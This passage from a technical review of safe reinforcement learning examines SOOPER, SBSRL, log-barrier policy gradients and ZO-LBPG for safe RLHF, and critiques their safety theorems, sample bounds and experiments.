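The agent improves its policy in simulated runs of the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the check would trigger a switch to the baseline, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. For example, if a shortcut earns 5 before the switch and the estimate for the baseline is 20, the shortcut is worth 25. The agent therefore learns to prefer a route that earns 40 without triggering the check. Because the simulated problem has no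 constraint, standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

The agent also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain places. The bonus has to encourage it to learn where the reward is and to learn enough about costs to make the check less pessimistic. DOPE and ActSafe have a separate phase before they pursue reward, but SOOPER pursues reward from the first episode. Wendl and colleagues can therefore bound the regret over all N episodes by a constant times Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ is the possible information gain. The bound on average regret per episode falls to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7).

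The theorems assume the following:

- The noise is Gaussian and independent at each step.
- The designer knows limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a value of B for the dynamics.
- The model is calibrated.
- The baseline satisfies the budget in every model in the initial uncertainty set.
- The environment resets after each episode.

### A gap when outcomes are random

The safety theorem states that SOOPER's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The switching rule does not ensure this when cost depends heavily on chance. Suppose the budget is 10, there is no discounting, and the agent's cost estimates are exact. One action leads to a harmless place 90% of the time and otherwise to a place where even the baseline incurs a cost of 50. Its expected cost is 5, so the rule allows it. In the harmless place, the agent has incurred no cost and may take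 another action with a cost of 9. The expected total is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 50 = 13.1, which is over the budget.

The policy can exceed the budget because lucky runs use up the part that should have offset the unlucky ones. Chow and Pavone's approach avoids this by dividing the remaining budget among the possible next states in advance. If the outcome of each action is nearly certain, lucky and unlucky runs hardly differ, so the excess is small.

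### SOOPER with neural networks

The practical version of SOOPER replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn from the same data but start from different random values. The spread of their predictions serves as σₙ. The networks usually disagree more where they have little data, but nothing guarantees that the true value lies within the spread. For example, if all the data come from a dry floor, every network may predict good grip on a wet floor.

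The implementation departs from the theorem in three other ways. The designer tunes λ instead of calculating it. The agent learns the reward and cost functions as well as the dynamics, which the theory allows only with extra smoothness assumptions. The agent also updates its policy a fixed number of times without checking that it has found the best policy. In addition, the experiments report the undiscounted cost, while the theorem bounds the discounted cost.

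Wendl and colleagues trained baselines in simulators with the wrong physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then let the agent learn under the correct physics. They used five tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, with five random seeds each. SOOPER's highest average cost stayed within the budget in all five tasks. SOOPER also earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget. The other methods were two standard CMDP algorithms, which do not try to stay safe during training, and SAILR, which, like SOOPER, hands control to a backup policy.

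Further tests examined single parts of the design:

- Without the early end to simulated runs, the agent kept triggering the baseline and its costs stayed high in two tasks, because it never learned that its plans would be interrupted.
- When the researchers halved the size of the goal, a backup policy that only braked kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly than with a baseline that could already reach a larger goal.
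- Adding random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1 did not cause violations, although the theory assumes a different kind of noise.

They also ran SOOPER on a real race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller chose an action 60 times per second, with delays in both steering and measurement. Over five seeds, the car's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and its reward ended up about twice that of the baseline. The cost measures the kinetic energy of collisions, so a light touch counts for much less than a crash, and the car may have hit tyres while staying within the budget.

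### Checking each plan against sampled environments

Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, draws M functions at random from the Gaussian process before learning begins. Each function is a complete possible version of the dynamics. The agent may run a policy only if its expected cost is at most d − Δ in all M versions. After each episode, the algorithm clips every sampled function to the current confidence interval, so the samples get closer to the true dynamics as data arrive. The algorithm has no fallback during an episode, because the whole policy must already be safe.

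The proof needs at least one sampled function to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The margin Δ covers the remaining error:

Δ = ζ √D T² C / σ_w,

where T is the number of steps in an episode and C is the maximum cost per step. With four state variables, 100 steps, C = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, an error of 0.001 requires a margin of 200, twice the highest cost an episode can have. To reduce the margin to 1, ζ would have to be 0.000005.

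A random function rarely comes that close. The number of samples that makes a close one likely is about

M = ln(1/δ) × exp( D (B²/2 + φ) ),

where e^(−φ) is the probability that one random function, for one state variable, stays within ζ of zero everywhere. With B = 1, φ = 5 and δ = 0.1, two state variables require about 138,000 samples and seven require about 10¹⁷. A smaller ζ increases φ, so a narrower margin needs more samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples worked in practice.

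SBSRL also has an unusual exploration rule. It requires a minimum total uncertainty along the planned path instead of giving a bonus for exploring. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets the minimum, the rule changes nothing. If no safe policy meets it, the model is accurate for all of them, so the agent stops exploring and returns the best safe policy it can find. The theorem guarantees that this happens after a finite number of episodes.

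The returned policy is near-optimal only among policies that the agent can reach from its starting policy along a continuous path of safe policies. Suppose a robot can pass a pit on the left or on the right, and every policy in between sends the robot into the pit. A robot that starts with the route on the left may never find the route on the right, even if it is better. Safe islands cause the same problem for SafeMDP.

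### SBSRL's violations during training

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two tasks, the pendulum and a cart that has to swing up a pole, using 30 samples. The planner penalized constraint violations instead of strictly enforcing the constraints. SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode of the main experiment, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

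The main experiment did not use the sampling method from the proof. It drew a new random prediction at every step, so a simulated run did not follow any single version of the dynamics. A separate comparison, again with five seeds per method, tested this choice:

| Sampling method | Covered by the proof | Violation, pendulum | Violation, cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions drawn once and then clipped | Yes | None | None |
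| New functions drawn after each episode | Not directly | None | Average over seeds 0.006, worst single runs 0.025 |
| A new prediction at every step | No | None | None |

The middle method's standard deviations are so large relative to its averages that one of the five seeds must account for the whole violation. The worst run in that seed exceeded the budget of 1.5 by about 0.13, or 8%.

For the race car and the larger simulated tasks, an ensemble of five neural networks replaces the samples. Vignola and colleagues say that this version is a heuristic and that the theorems do not cover it. They first trained the networks on 25,000 transitions from a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three trials, with a cost budget of 15, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. A version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs.

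In simulation, SBSRL stayed within the budget and earned more reward than SOOPER when both started from the same data. The 25 runs per task came from only five sets of pretrained networks. ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL share several authors at ETH Zurich, so they are not independent confirmations of one another.

### A barrier at the edge of the budget

The methods so far need a model that is accurate enough to predict costs. Ni and Kamgarpour avoid this by adjusting the policy's parameters directly, as CPO does, but with an objective that keeps the policy away from the limit. For one constraint, the log-barrier objective is

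V(π) + η log(d − C(π)),

where η is a small positive number. As the slack d − C(π) approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no policy on the boundary can be optimal.

For the two-speed machine, whose budget is 3, running fast with probability p gives an objective of 2 + 8p + η log(3 − 10p), where 3 − 10p is the slack. The slope is 8 − 10η/(3 − 10p). With η = 0.1 and a slack of 1, the slope is 7, so p increases. With a slack of 0.05, the slope is −12, so p decreases. The best p is 0.2875, which leaves a slack of 0.125 and gives a value of 4.3, compared with 4.4 at the limit.

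The barrier alone does not keep the policy safe, since a large step could jump over it. The step size must also be limited. Let α be a lower estimate of the slack, b an upper estimate of how fast the slack changes in the direction of the step, and M a bound on the curvature. The length of the step may be at most

α / (√(Mα) + 2b).

A step of length ℓ reduces the slack by at most bℓ + Mℓ²/2. At the maximum length, this is at most α/2, so each update leaves at least half of the slack. For the machine, b is 10 and M is zero. Starting from always slow, p can rise to 0.15, then 0.225, then 0.2625, while the slack falls from 3 to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. A second limit, which ensures that each step improves the objective, slows the approach further. The multiplier method instead switched the same machine back and forth between always slow and always fast.

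### Why the barrier method needs so many samples

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm produces satisfies the constraints and the last one is within about ε of the optimum. This takes on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. An earlier policy-gradient method needs only on the order of ε⁻⁴, but it guarantees zero violation only on average over all its policies. At ε = 0.1, guaranteeing safety at every update therefore takes about 100 times as many samples.

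The exponent comes from estimating the slack near the boundary. To lose only ε of reward, the agent needs an η of about ε, and the slack can then shrink to a multiple of ε. The barrier's slope contains η divided by the slack, so it can magnify an error in the slack by up to about 1/ε. The agent must therefore estimate the slack to within about ε², which takes ε⁻⁴ sample runs per update, and it needs about ε⁻² updates.

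The method works with continuous states and neural network policies, but the theorem requires the agent to start with a policy that has slack. It also requires that, near the boundary, some direction increases the slack of every constraint close to its limit. Finally, the family of policies must be rich enough, because whatever it cannot represent leaves a permanent error.

### Learning safely from human judgments

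*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the barrier method to a case in which the agent never receives a numerical reward or cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. The aim is to make the responses as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmlessness above a required level.

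Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, has to try out slightly altered policies to find out which changes help, and people see the responses of these policies too. The researchers therefore require the altered policies to be safe as well. Each update has three stages:

1. Evaluators judge whether responses from the current policy are harmless enough. The algorithm turns the share of positive answers into an estimate of the slack and subtracts a margin for error.
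2. The algorithm alters the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions. Evaluators compare each altered policy's response with the original. Both policies use the same random numbers, so their responses differ only where the change in parameters matters.
3. The algorithm estimates the slope of the barrier objective from these comparisons and takes a step that leaves at least half of the slack.

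Chen and colleagues prove that all of these policies are safe with high probability. For a policy with n parameters, the number of sample runs is of order ε⁻⁶ + n³ε⁻⁵, and the number of human judgments is of order ε⁻⁸ + n⁵ε⁻⁷. They emphasise that the leading terms do not depend on n, but for the judgments, the n⁵ε⁻⁷ term is smaller only when ε is below 1/n⁵, which is about 0.00003 for eight parameters.

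The constants are another obstacle. The proof guarantees a slack of at least cη, where c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. With three constraints and a ratio of 0.1 between the two slopes in the formula, c is about 10⁻⁸. The bound on the number of runs contains 1/c⁴, which is then about 10³².

### Tests on a small CMDP and a language model

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with a method that adjusts a multiplier. They ran the comparison on a random CMDP with six states and three constraints, and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters. They froze the language model and trained an add-on with only eight parameters.

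| Test | Unsafe policies, multiplier method | Lowest slack, multiplier method | Unsafe policies, ZO-LBPG | Lowest slack, ZO-LBPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDP, low noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | None | 0.052 |
| CMDP, high noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | None | 0.048 |
| Language model | 43.5% | −0.51 | None | 0.025 |

For ZO-LBPG, the lowest slack in the CMDP covers both the main and the altered policies, while the lowest slack for the language model covers only the main ones. ZO-LBPG raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the multiplier method raised it to 2.94. The multiplier method still averaged 2.86 when only its safe policies were counted.

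The researchers used helpfulness and harmlessness scores from two other models to simulate 256 evaluators per question, and no person judged any of the responses. Over 300 updates, this comes to about 157 million simulated judgments, far more than people could provide.

The settings for the CMDP are also much looser than the theorem requires. The researchers measured the curvature of the objective during the runs and used five times the largest value, which an agent could not know before its first update. They based the margins for error on the spread of the data, as in Ni and Kamgarpour's experiments. They also allowed a 5% chance of error at each of 2,000 updates, so the theorem's bound on the total probability of error is 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

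A policy that meets the theorem's conditions can still give harmful answers to some prompts, because the constraint applies to the average over all prompts.
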